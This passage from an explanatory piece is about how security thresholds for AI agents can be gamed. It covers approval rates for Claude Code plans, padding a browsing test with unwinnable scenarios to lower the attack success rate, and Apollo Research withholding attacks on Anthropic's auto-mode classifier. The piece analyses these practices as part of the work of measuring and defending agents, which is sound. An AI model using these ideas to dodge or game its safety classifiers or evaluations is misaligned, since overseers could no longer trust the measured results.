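Human review can still help if the operator reserves it for a few important decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. The gap suggests that people read what they are asked to approve when requests are rare and important, though users may simply disagree with plans more often.

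### When the threshold becomes a target

If regulators or large customers required an attack success rate below 0.1%, developers would have a strong reason to reach that rate on the official test, and they could do so without making the agent safer. In the July browsing test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. Adding 1,000 scenarios in which no attack can succeed would bring the rate below 1%.

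Developers need not be dishonest for this to happen. Zvi observes that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage that measure. He also expects companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Advance commitments are supposed to prevent that kind of decision under pressure. He thinks companies should sometimes relax a rule on good evidence, but should face greater consequences for doing so than they do now.

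Timm and colleagues accept that developers will train against their published list of techniques. They think this is useful because every model should resist common attacks. They plan to revise the standard as attacks improve. Between revisions, a pass will become weaker evidence because developers will have fixed the listed weaknesses first.

Keeping some attacks secret from the developer helps show whether a defense has really improved. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on auto mode's classifier and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to attacks it had never seen, so the improvement was probably real. But a secret set becomes less useful each time it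 is reused, because the developer can learn a little about its contents from each published score.

A limit on outcomes, such as one leaked mailbox a year, is harder to meet by changing the test than a limit on attack success rate. But a developer can appear to meet it by not looking for leaks. Someone else would have to count them, and nobody is yet responsible for doing that for agents.
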